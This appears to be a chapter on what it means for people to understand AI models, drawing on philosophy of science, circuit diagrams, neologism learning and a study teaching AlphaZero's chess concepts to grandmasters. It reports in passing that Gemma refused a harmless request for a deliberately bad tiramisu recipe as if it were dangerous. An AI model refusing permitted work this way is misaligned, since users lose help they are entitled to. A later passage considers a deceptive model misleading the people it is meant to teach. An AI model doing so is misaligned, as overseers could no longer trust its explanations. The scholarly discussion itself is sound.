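Speith and colleagues take the same approach further and propose that research on explainable AI should treat understanding as a set of abilities. They want a working concept rather than an account of what understanding ultimately is, and they set four criteria for it. The concept should draw on research from the disciplines involved, cover the kinds of understanding that different people need, allow researchers to measure understanding, and make clear how understanding helps with goals such as fairness and accountability.

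Speith and colleagues argue that abilities meet all four requirements. Philosophers, educational psychologists and AI researchers already describe understanding through what people can do, and their lists overlap. Abilities also vary with the situation, while a phrase like "sufficient understanding" does not, and Speith and colleagues criticize the draft of Article 14 for this fault. They sort the abilities into six clusters.

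| Ability | What it involves | What the auditor could do with the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Knowing what a piece of information stands for | Read a box as an attention head and the arrow as information passing between heads |
| Assessing | Judging when something about a system is inadequate or too risky | See that the circuit could make the model repeat an earlier misspelling |
| Predicting | Anticipating what the system will do | Say that A B C D B also favours C |
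| Intervening | Changing an input or the system itself to reach a goal | Find a change to the text, or a head to disable, that removes the boost to C |
| Explaining | Giving causes, or describing the parts and how they interact | Say why the second head fails when the first is off |
| Designing | Specifying the parts of a system and their organisation so that it meets its requirements | Write out two heads that would do the job in a blank network |

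The abilities tend to become more demanding down the table, though Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level. Someone may have only one of these two abilities, since intervening may take technical know-how and explaining takes the ability to put things into words. Designing is so hard that Speith and colleagues know of no study that tests people on it. Training a neural network doesn't count as designing it, since the person who trains it doesn't specify how it works. The OpenAI team came much closer to designing when it set the weights of curve detectors by hand.

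The order is only a tendency. Someone who knows a hiring system thoroughly can explain how it reached a ranking but may be unable to assess the ranking because they know nothing about the job. How far down the table an explanation should aim also depends on who needs it. In Speith and colleagues' running example, a company's AI system ranks job applicants. A manager who only wants to follow its advice needs to recognise that "10" is a rank. April, a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination, needs to assess whether a protected attribute such as gender influenced the result. An outside auditor needs to assess the system's statistics and predict whether it will stay fair, and a developer repairing an unfair system needs to intervene.

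People may be able to identify the factor that decided a system's advice without being able to predict its advice in new situations. Páez describes an experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues gave people different explanations of a system's advice. Rules helped people identify the decisive factor but did not help them predict new advice. Statements about how the advice would have changed under other conditions helped with neither. It would therefore be a mistake to report an improvement in either ability simply as "understanding".

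*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding more simply into comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, and enabledness, which is knowing how to do something. Both range from shallow to deep. The paper's example is a short program that prints a song about 99 bottles, with one bottle fewer in each verse. A person with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song, and one with deep comprehension may notice that it will eventually print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, while deep enabledness lets a person rearrange the program to fix the grammar.

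A person can have either kind of understanding without the other, although Buschmeier and colleagues think that each usually supports the other and that the extreme combinations are rare. Native English speakers say "I am reading" and "I read" in the right places but often can't explain the choice. Conversely, a person might know all about spinning wheels and fibres but be unable to spin a usable thread. Psychologists call such unused learning inert knowledge. An auditor might have inert knowledge of the circuit if they could describe it well but didn't realize it might be responsible when they saw a model repeat a customer's misspelled name.

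This slightly complicates the six clusters. If understanding is just a set of abilities, inert knowledge should count for little, whereas Buschmeier and colleagues can count it as deep comprehension. They concede, though, that comprehension can be observed only through abilities, such as answering a question, so the disagreement is mainly about which abilities to look for. An auditor who writes reports may need mostly comprehension, while a developer who has to remove a fault will need to be able to do so.

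### Understanding by rote, and understanding that doesn't show

One objection to the ability view is that people can fake the abilities. Our auditor could memorise two sentences about the heads and recite them. If a system has only a few possible outputs, a person could also guess the right one by luck. Speith and colleagues reply that someone who recites or guesses is not really explaining or predicting. Researchers can detect both by asking people to reformulate the explanation or to predict what happens in a range of altered cases.

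The first half of this reply may be circular. If the only reason recitation doesn't count as explaining is that the person doesn't understand what they recite, then the account defines understanding by an ability that is itself defined by understanding. The second half is better. Nobody can memorise an answer for every possible sequence of tokens, so an auditor who handles many new sequences must have learned something general.

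But they may not have learned the mechanism. "Find the last time this token appeared and predict what came next" is a short rule that anyone could pick up by watching the model's outputs. It gives the right answer for A B C D B and thousands of other sequences, and a person could apply it without having heard of attention heads. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, warns against this confusion in science generally. The range and precision of people's predictions are a rough measure of their understanding, but people can predict how an object will behave without being able to state what they know about it. A researcher would have to ask about the parts to find out whether an auditor knows the mechanism or only the rule. For example, the researcher could ask what happens at the final B if the first-layer head is off, which the rule doesn't cover.

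People can also rely on tools or other people for some of the understanding. Speith and colleagues mention stakeholders who leave the thinking to a reliable explanation tool, and Buschmeier and colleagues describe programmers who rely on web searches, colleagues or chatbots. Buschmeier and colleagues regard flexible use of such help as a real form of enabledness, but only up to a point, since even asking a good question takes some comprehension. Whether such help is enough for the auditor depends on its being available when needed. It also depends on who provides it, since an auditor who can assess a company's model only with the company's own chatbot is in a weak position.

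The opposite worry is that people may understand something and be unable to show it. Explaining requires language and intervening requires some physical capacity, and a person could lack either and still understand. Strevens discusses a case from Peter Lipton in which people play with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Afterwards they may see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, although they can't put it into words. Lipton took this as understanding without an explanation, while Strevens replies that they have grasped an explanation they can't articulate. Both agree that these people understand. Stuart adds evidence from a four-year study of ecologists, whose skills often developed before anyone had made the corresponding methods explicit.

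Ylikoski sets a stricter standard for science, where people have to be able to communicate what they understand. Some of the roles in the last section have a similar requirement. Auditors who can't say what they found are of little use to the person who hired them, even if they understand it themselves. Speith and colleagues take roughly this view. They accept that abilities may not capture the whole concept of understanding, but argue that when other people depend on someone's understanding, that person has to be able to use it.

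Krishnan thinks these abilities are more plausibly a result of interpretability than what interpretability is, and would rather researchers aim directly at goals such as fairness. Speith and colleagues answer that different goals often require the same abilities, so the abilities are worth studying separately. They also point out that some goals include understanding. A company could make its hiring system perfectly fair, but April would still need to understand something to know that it was fair.

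Stuart thinks the ability view needs repair for a different reason, which is that it counts too many abilities as understanding. A person with sharper eyesight sees more detail but doesn't understand more as a result, and a person standing in an archive doesn't understand history just by being there. Stuart reserves the word "skill" for abilities like a radiologist's ability to see a tumour in an X-ray, which the radiologist has learned through practice, can direct deliberately and could teach. In Stuart's account, people have pragmatic understanding of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully to reach their goals, and deserve credit for having gained those skills.

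Suppose software lets the auditor switch off any head with a click. The auditor can then intervene on the circuit, in a sense, but so can someone clicking at random. A skilled auditor would know which head to switch off to test a suspicion, and could still do this if the same circuit appeared in different layers of another model. Stuart says that skills are better developed the more robust they are to such changes, and this seems the most useful part of the account for judging whether people understand AI. The condition about credit matters less here. An auditor who saw at once how the circuit worked would understand it as well as one who had struggled for weeks, and a regulator has no reason to care which of them deserves more praise. Stuart allows that easy cases may involve a kind of understanding that doesn't deserve praise. Stuart also leaves open whether people must correctly recognise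 that they have the skill, or can underrate themselves and still understand.

### Does the explanation have to be true?

Now suppose the researcher made a mistake, so the auditor's diagram is wrong and the model continues repeated sequences in some other way. The auditor can still follow the diagram, answer questions about it and teach it to others. Does the auditor understand anything?

People can understand an explanation even if it is false. Strevens gives the example of chemists' old theory that materials release a substance called phlogiston when they burn. The theory is false, yet historians of chemistry understand it, because they can use it to explain things as its supporters would have. Strevens calls this "understanding with" a theory.

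Understanding the model is different from understanding an explanation of it. Strevens holds that understanding why something happens is factive, which means that a person can have it only if the explanation is true. Some creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may grasp every part of this story and feel that it makes sense, but they do not understand how the canyon formed. Strevens grants them a narrow kind of understanding, which concerns only what is in their heads, but insists that people almost never mean this by the word. On this view, the auditor with the mistaken diagram understands the diagram but not the model.

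Many philosophers of science think this is too strict, because scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. Physicists treat gas molecules as points that don't attract one another, and biologists assume infinitely large populations. Catherine Elgin argues that such models can give understanding if they are "true enough". Angela Potochnik argues that they often work because they share the relevant functions of the thing they represent. De Regt also drops the requirement of truth, and instead requires that explanations fit the evidence and be internally consistent. *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* goes further, arguing that understanding is the ability to manipulate a representation of the world in ways that satisfy the interests that matter in the context, and that truth is valuable for understanding only because it makes representations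 more usable.

The two sides do disagree about particular cases. Stuart writes that scientists who skilfully manipulated and measured combustion had pragmatic understanding, even if they thought they were studying phlogiston. Strevens can't think of a conversation in which one could say, without a lot of hedging, that phlogiston theorists understood combustion. There could well be similar cases in AI. Engineers might learn to steer a model reliably by strengthening a feature they call "honesty", but be wrong about why this works because the feature actually responds to formal language.

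### Páez's case for useful falsehoods in AI

Páez applies the permissive view to machine learning. On this account, people understand a complex object if they can identify its parts and how those parts depend on one another well enough to use that knowledge. They might use it to reason about what would happen in other circumstances, build a model, improve the system or even game it. There is no single benchmark for understanding, because what counts as success depends on who is using the knowledge and why.

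Páez thinks that people can often get this understanding from a surrogate model, a simpler model M that approximates the outputs of the original model f:

M(x) ≈ f(x)

One of Páez's examples is a short list of if-then rules for estimating the risk of a stroke, about as complex as the scoring systems that doctors already use. Another is a decision tree, in which a user can follow another branch to see what would have led to a different output. Such a surrogate is bound to be wrong somewhere. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the same model, so nobody would need both. Páez replies that a surrogate only has to be true enough for its purpose, and "causal enough" to show how the parts are connected. Will Fleisher has similarly defended explainable-AI methods as idealised models like those used in science.

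Páez thinks less of methods that explain one output at a time, because they may show that an output changes when an input changes, but not why. By this standard, the Eiffel Tower patch gives very little understanding on its own.

A surrogate is not a mechanistic explanation, though, because it only has to match the original's outputs. A person could use one successfully and know nothing about the original's internal parts. Páez doesn't see this as a problem, arguing that deep networks have no genuine mechanisms to describe. In this argument, a network is a mathematical object, and only numbers pass between its nodes. The real causes are in the hardware, and nobody can match them to the mathematical operations. Páez adds that nobody can access the hidden layers to verify the numbers in them.

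The last point is wrong for any model whose weights are available, since researchers can read every number in it. The argument about causes is more serious, but it depends on what a cause is. If causes have to transmit something physical, such as energy, then attention heads as mathematical objects don't cause anything. Many philosophers instead hold that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, and activation patching tests for this. Páez concedes that an account of explanation of this kind would suit machine learning better than the ones the chapter rejects, but also sees problems with it.

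One of those problems bears on factivity. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski hold that understanding something means being able to draw correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different, and they take this to require truth. Páez objects that many such what-if statements are impossible to verify, so we can't demand that they be true. That objection is fair for history or the climate, where nobody can rerun the past with one thing changed. But researchers can rerun a language model on the same text with one head switched off, as often as they like. What-if claims are about as easy to check in neural networks as anywhere, so those who want understanding to be factive can ask for more evidence here than in most sciences.

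### When may a circuit diagram simplify?

No diagram that a person can read will include everything in a large model, so mechanistic understanding would be impossible if explanations could contain no falsehoods. Strevens requires an explanation to be correct, but he thinks an idealised model can be correct even though it is literally false. In his view, physicists who ignore the long-range forces between gas molecules are really claiming, correctly, that those forces make no difference to whether Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, approximately holds. Economists who assume perfectly rational people are likewise claiming that irrationality makes no difference to whatever they are explaining, which is often far from obvious.

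The auditor's diagram has two boxes and leaves out the rest of the network. If we read it as Strevens reads the ideal gas, the omission means that the rest makes no difference to whether the model continues repeated sequences. Researchers can test this by replacing the rest of the network's states with states from an unrelated text and checking whether the two heads still boost C. If they do, the omission is an acceptable idealisation; otherwise, the diagram has left out something that matters.

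A circuit in a large model typically explains most of the variation in a behaviour but not all of it, so the omitted parts make some difference. A diagram of such a circuit might be right about what the model usually does but wrong about particular cases, just as the ideal gas model is approximately right about gases only under ordinary conditions. This is good enough for a student who wants the general idea, but not for an auditor looking for the unusual inputs on which the model goes wrong, because the omitted parts may strongly affect the model's behaviour on those inputs.

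Merging parts raises a slightly different problem. In a large model, several heads may do the first head's copying, and the researcher may draw them as one box. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to know which texts trigger the behaviour. But a developer who finds one of the heads and switches it off, expecting the behaviour to stop, could be wrong, because the other heads may keep copying. The researcher presumably meant that the number of heads makes no difference to the behaviour, and assumed nobody would read the box as a single component.

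Strevens says that we need a "translation manual" to get from the literal content of an idealised model to what it really means. Physicists learn theirs in training, so they don't expect to find molecules without size. An affected person or a regulator who sees a simplified circuit diagram may have no such manual. Without one, they can't tell whether one box means one component, or whether the blank space around the circuit means that nothing else is involved. So a diagram that is a harmless idealisation for the researchers who drew it might mislead the people they show it to. Anyone who shows laypeople a simplified mechanism should therefore tell them what the diagram leaves out and which parts to take literally.

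Some false explanations cannot be translated into true ones. Suppose an explanation says that a model looks landmarks up in a list of cities, but the model contains nothing like that list. Strevens would reject this explanation as firmly as he would the creationists' flood. Páez might accept it as true enough for someone who only wants to know which city the model will name.

Strevens and Páez would look for different evidence. Strevens would want experiments on the model that show which parts make a difference, and some sign that the person grasps the result. Páez would want to see people succeed with the explanation in the tasks that matter to them. If those tasks include predicting what happens when somebody disables part of the model, people who rely on the list of cities will soon fail, and Páez would have to reject it too. A false explanation is less likely to pass when the tasks are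 more varied.

The dispute therefore matters most where people need to do only a few things with an explanation. A simple but false explanation might help a job applicant predict every decision an employer's system will make about them. On the usability view, the applicant would understand the system if they cared only about prediction. But people who challenge a decision usually want to know the real reason for it, so the explanation must also be true to serve their interests.

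Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, argues that accuracy and ability are both good features of a state of understanding, and that we can judge them separately. Researchers could then report how accurate an explanation is and what people can do with it, without first settling whether understanding must be factive. Reporting both would also help them decide what to do next. An auditor who can't do much with an accurate diagram probably needs teaching or a clearer drawing, but if the diagram is wrong and the auditor is already fluent with it, more teaching would only make them more skilled at using a wrong diagram.

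## Do people have the concepts these explanations need?

Researchers can teach an auditor what an attention head is because they already have the concept. But a model may also rely on patterns that nobody has a concept for. A researcher could then draw an accurate diagram of the mechanism and still be unable to label one of its parts.

The philosopher Florian Boge has raised a version of this worry, called w-opacity, which Kästner and Crook (2024) discuss in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. People may not know what information a trained system has learned to use from its data. Suppose a model detects a disease from X-rays. Engineers can follow every multiplication between the image and the diagnosis, but they may not know which feature of the lungs the model is detecting. If it is a texture that no radiologist has distinguished from others, no existing word will describe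 it.

Kästner and Crook treat w-opacity as part of a larger problem. A mechanistic explanation also has to cover how the model's parts encode and process what it has learned, and people may lack concepts for that too. For instance, everyone knows what a repeated word is, but few people have thought about a component that copies information about each word to the next position.

Labeling a feature doesn't necessarily help because, as Rabiza points out, understanding the label typically depends on what the reader already knows. One feature Anthropic found in its small language model responds to HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page. A web developer learns a lot from the label "HTTP requests", but most other people learn very little. A web developer could teach them this concept, whereas someone would first have to form a concept for the X-ray texture.

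### Researchers can invent concepts

Kästner and Crook reply that forming new concepts is an ordinary part of science. Biologists have repeatedly found useful ways to describe unfamiliar and complex things, and people who study neural networks can borrow their concepts. The OpenAI team that studied curve detectors borrowed from systems biology the idea of a network motif, a recurring pattern of connections. One such motif is a group of neurons that detect the same shape at different angles. Kästner and Crook say researchers can invent a concept when there is none to borrow.

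They also describe a case that supports this reply. Researchers fooled CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet, by sticking handwritten labels on objects. CLIP identified an apple labeled "phone" as a phone. Researchers also found neurons inside the model that respond both to images and to text. These neurons help explain why CLIP relied on the label, which highlighting the label as the important part of the picture would not do. Ordinary language has no word for the category "a thing or its written name", but most people can probably grasp it from one sentence and then predict how CLIP will classify the apple.

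This category is easier to understand because both of its halves are familiar. A texture that nobody has noticed before may not be built from familiar parts, and it may be impossible to define in one sentence. Kästner and Crook still see little reason to think that networks contain structure so alien that people fundamentally cannot grasp it, though they admit that much depends on what "grasp" means.

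Kästner and Crook's reply shows at most that researchers can form the concepts they need. That is enough for Kästner and Crook, who are defending mechanistic interpretability against the charge that it can't succeed. They also note that laypeople often trust a technology because they believe someone understands it deeply. But the reply does not show that people other than researchers can learn the new concepts. Biologists learn the concepts of their field over years of training, while a regulator may have only an afternoon to learn these.

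### New words for what models represent

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining neologisms, or new words, for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach to machines. The paper assumes that some concepts belong only to humans and some only to machines, and that even those that seem to be shared probably differ on close inspection.

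Hewitt and colleagues think that using existing words for what networks do can mislead. In 2017 OpenAI found a single neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather write sentiment with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the neuron probably differs from the human idea of sentiment in systematic ways. Researchers like to find human-like things in networks, and a familiar name makes it easy to stop looking for differences.

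A good word also has the right level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" covers so much that it conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues think a complete map of a model's circuits would also be too detailed. Biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* but still don't meaningfully understand how the animal works. Hewitt and colleagues add that people may be unable to understand the parts mechanistic researchers identify, because researchers choose them without regard to what people can learn.

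Hewitt and colleagues grant that people may be able to describe any machine concept in existing words, if necessary at length. But they argue that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine, whereas a short word like "house" can go into "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin words, but their concession weakens the claim in their title. If a paragraph of ordinary English can convey a concept, then people can understand it with their existing vocabulary, only more slowly. For example, chess players find "fork" a handy word, but a beginner learns it from a sentence about one piece attacking two others.

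A new word won't by itself convey a concept that a paragraph can't. Hewitt and colleagues write that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean we understand it. They borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best when a task is just beyond what they can do alone but possible with help. A new word is useful for concepts in that range.

### How a model learns a new word

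Hewitt and colleagues also show how to teach a word to a model. They add a new token w to its vocabulary and give it a vector of its own, called an embedding. Then they write prompts that contain the word, each paired with one response that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new vector, E, to minimise

average of L(x, y₊, y₋) over the training examples

Here x is the prompt, y₊ is the response that fits and y₋ is the one that doesn't. The loss L is low when the model favours y₊. Everything else in the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

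In two of their three experiments, the researchers taught human concepts to Gemma, an open model from Google, using new words. One word stood for "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. Gemma never met the length limits when the prompt used the ordinary word, but often did with the new one. Another stood for variety. When asked for a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always gave 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly picked number. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

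The third experiment went the other way and is closer to the problem of explanation. Gemma wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them. The researchers then trained a word on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, so the word stands for whatever Gemma rates as good. When asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when asked for an "extremely not good" one, it refused, as if the request were dangerous. Gemma's average scores for the two kinds of response differed modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

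A person could learn from this, for example, that Gemma rates refusals poorly, but they would learn it by reading and looking for what the responses have in common. The word makes it easy to ask for more examples, but the person still has to work out the concept.

### When the model explains its own word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later asked, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, whether the model could do some of that work by describing the word. They trained words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers, on a small version of Gemma 3. On average, the words closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples, though the word for long answers closed only 36 per cent.

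Gemma could often describe the words too, even though its training included no descriptions of them. It described the responses that go with the wrong-answer word as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The researchers checked such descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way, a test they call plug-in evaluation. Longer descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83 per cent of the gap on average.

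This test measures a description's effect on a model, so a description can pass it without being useful to a person. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of its word for single-sentence answers, it suggested "lack", among other words. They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average length of its responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the same request, the median length of responses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call words like this machine-only synonyms, because no English speaker would take "lack" to mean "brief".

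The longer descriptions can have a similar fault. The one for the wrong-answer word closed 127 per cent of the gap, so it made Gemma's answers even more wrong than the training examples. Yet its instructions are to be either enthusiastic and slightly confused or unhelpful and brief, and often to reply with one random word or a string of characters. A reader would probably expect gibberish, and might not guess that the word stood for incorrect answers.

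The researchers could see this mismatch because they already knew what the word meant. People already have most of the concepts they tested. The closest to a machine concept was a word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference response. Gemma produced such responses 67 per cent of the time when the prompt used the word, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt gave a few examples instead. Nobody has a ready description of what makes Gemini assign a response a high probability, so researchers can't check Gemma's description of the concept against a known meaning. To find out whether people can learn a concept like that, researchers would have to teach it to them and test them on new cases.

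### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human. It uses a neural network to explore possible continuations before choosing the most promising move.

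The researchers looked for concepts that could explain why AlphaZero preferred one continuation to another. They represented each concept as a vector v in the network's internal states and looked for the solution to

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the network's internal state after t moves of the continuation AlphaZero chose, and zₜ⁻ is the corresponding state in a continuation it rejected. The concept must therefore be at least as strong after each move of the chosen continuation as after the same number of moves in the rejected one. The inequality is reversed for concepts that AlphaZero avoids. Minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps most of the numbers in v at zero, which removes irrelevant information.

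This produced many candidates, which Schut and colleagues filtered in two ways. They first tested whether another AI could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions exemplifying the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on new ones. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games could account for them too well, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

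Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's moves in puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
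|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the teaching and about 47 per cent afterwards. (A preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the fourth player's final score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 of 16.) The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and worse on 2.

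The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Each player's gain on a concept is a whole number of puzzles, and scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts and fell on 2, so the usual calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

A more serious problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players. They compared the AI student with students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and found that the puzzles for a specific concept helped more. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may have learned something more general, such as that the answer to these puzzles tends to be a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think top players are less susceptible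 to it than others, because they look for unobvious moves all the time. That is plausible, but testing it would require a control group. They assigned puzzles randomly to the first and last rounds, which guards against deliberately putting easier puzzles at the end, but with four per concept, one set could still be easier by chance.

### What the grandmasters may have learned

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster immediately moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, tempting Black to chase it off with a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king less safe, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's bishop move "clever", and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

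Schut and colleagues describe the concept the player learned as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's plans. They concede that this description may be incomplete and that what the puzzles have in common is not immediately clear. Strong players already knew many of the ideas involved, but the way AlphaZero combined them was new.

The score is also an imperfect measure of whether someone has the concept. Another concept in the preprint involves giving up material to gain space on the board. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed an important part of the plan behind it, then failed a later puzzle because they were too worried about material, so the early success overstated their understanding. The score also understated what players understood in the final round, when they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their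 comments but decided against it and got no credit.

The study is still the most direct evidence that people can learn concepts from inside a model, and it suggests that w-opacity is not always permanent. But the concepts had already passed a test of teachability, so we can't tell from the results what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Schut and colleagues also chose pupils who were among the best players in the world, because new chess knowledge was most likely to be just within their reach. They suggest that other people might need different teaching.

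This result is also limited as evidence about mechanistic explanations, because the grandmasters never saw the vectors, which served only to select the puzzles. They learned to choose moves more like AlphaZero's, and could have done so without learning anything about how its network represents a position. Similarly, an auditor might learn to recognise the cases in which a model relies on a strange feature, which is useful but only part of understanding the mechanism.

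Some of what AlphaZero learns is familiar to people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could accurately predict the presence of many human chess concepts from the network's internal states, although it was never trained on human games. This method, like the logit lens, is only correlational, but the result suggests that people already have many of the concepts they need.

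### Could the model be the teacher?

Schut and colleagues suggest that players might learn more if they could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it responds. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) take this idea much further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They want a language model to teach users how it works through conversation. The model would keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, offer explanations without being asked, and adjust them as the conversation goes on.

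One of the proposal's hypothetical examples is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play, so it introduces a new concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability and answers questions about them. In another example, researchers disable connections inside a model while asking it to explain what has changed, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. The proposal addresses a real weakness of fixed explanations, which can't adapt when one reader needs to be told what an HTTP request is and another already knows.

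The approach depends on the model being cooperative, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where a deceptive model might mislead the person it is supposed to teach and methods that inspect the model directly may be better. They hope it would be hard for a model to keep up a false story while researchers change its internal states and check its statements against the results.

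Honesty isn't enough, though. Gemma had no apparent reason to deceive anyone when it offered "lack" as a synonym, but a person who believed it would still have been confused. A model that adapts to its user might also drift towards explanations the user finds easy to accept. Kim and colleagues warn that how a model represents its user can affect its behaviour in subtle and undesirable ways.

Their paper argues for this research but does not test the proposal on users. The proposal would look much weaker if people who had talked with a model could predict its behaviour no better than people who had spent the same time reading an explanation. It would also count against the proposal if users did well only with the model's help, or if the model's explanations often failed when researchers intervened on the parts it had described.

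Such results may be hard to obtain. The user's replies help shape the explanation, so no two people receive the same one, and Kim and colleagues expect this to make controlled comparisons and replication exceptionally difficult. Defenders of the method can also blame any failure on a bad conversation. To prevent this, they would have to say in advance which users the method should help and with what. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human users where appropriate, but a model might learn from a machine-only synonym that a person wouldn't understand.

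### Do single-purpose neurons narrow the gap?

Two findings from late 2026 suggest that the parts of a language model may be less strange than researchers had thought. Single neurons had seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron may have one function when its value is above zero and another when it is below. Anthropic researchers separately found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

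These findings should make parts of the model easier to label. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the model's internal states, so its features may leave something out, whereas a neuron is part of the model itself. A short description is also more likely to be accurate if the neuron mostly does one thing. But even an accurate description may not help people predict what the neuron will do.

A part of a model can have a single job that isn't familiar to people. Each of the AlphaZero vectors was meant to stand for one concept, and the people who found them still struggled to put those concepts into words. But Cammarata claims that most neurons are understandable, which is stronger than saying that each has one job. If researchers can say what most neurons in a model do, they have the concepts they need for most of its parts, and this counts against the most pessimistic form of Boge's worry.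 It may count for less outside language models. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which is a reason to expect them to divide the world up as people do, and that reason doesn't apply to a model trained on X-rays.

Even when anyone can name what each neuron in a language model does, people may have no concept for what hundreds of them do together to produce a behaviour. Something similar happened in the chess study, where grandmasters knew many of the ideas involved but had not seen them combined in that way.

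A single-purpose neuron can also make a familiar label look more accurate than it is. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim used the sentiment neuron as a warning because it seemed to have one human-like function. Researchers can check whether a label fits. The OpenAI team, for example, tested its curve detectors on artificial curves with different fills and colours, and ruled out the possibility that the neurons responded only to particular curved objects. That took a careful study of one family of neurons, and researchers are unlikely to test every label in a large language model as thoroughly.

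## Can people tell from a description what a part of a model does?

An accurate label is useful only if readers can tell from it what the feature responds to. Researchers test this by giving participants either a short description of a feature or some examples that strongly activate it, then asking them to predict which new texts or images will activate it. They check the answers by running the same inputs through the model and measuring the feature's activity.

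Suppose the description is "legal language", and the participant has to choose between a passage from a lease and a passage from a recipe. Someone who ignored the description would still be right half the time, so researchers compare scores with 50 per cent rather than zero. If people know the answer in a share k of cases and toss a coin in the rest, then on average

score = k + (1 − k)/2

A score of 75 per cent would therefore mean that people knew the answer only half the time.

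The score also depends on how similar the wrong option is to the right one. If the description is "legal language" and the options are a lease and a recipe, almost anyone can pick the lease. If the wrong option were a newspaper report of a trial, the participant would need to know whether the feature responds to legal subjects or only to the way lawyers write, which the description doesn't make clear.

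### Tests with image models

The first prediction tests were about whole models. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed testing explanations by having people predict a model's output from an input and an explanation. Hase and Bansal used such tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) to compare five explanation methods for models that classify text and tabular data. Only a few cases showed clear evidence that explanations helped, and people's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin and colleagues used 1,150 participants to test methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's decision. How much the highlighting helped varied widely between tasks.

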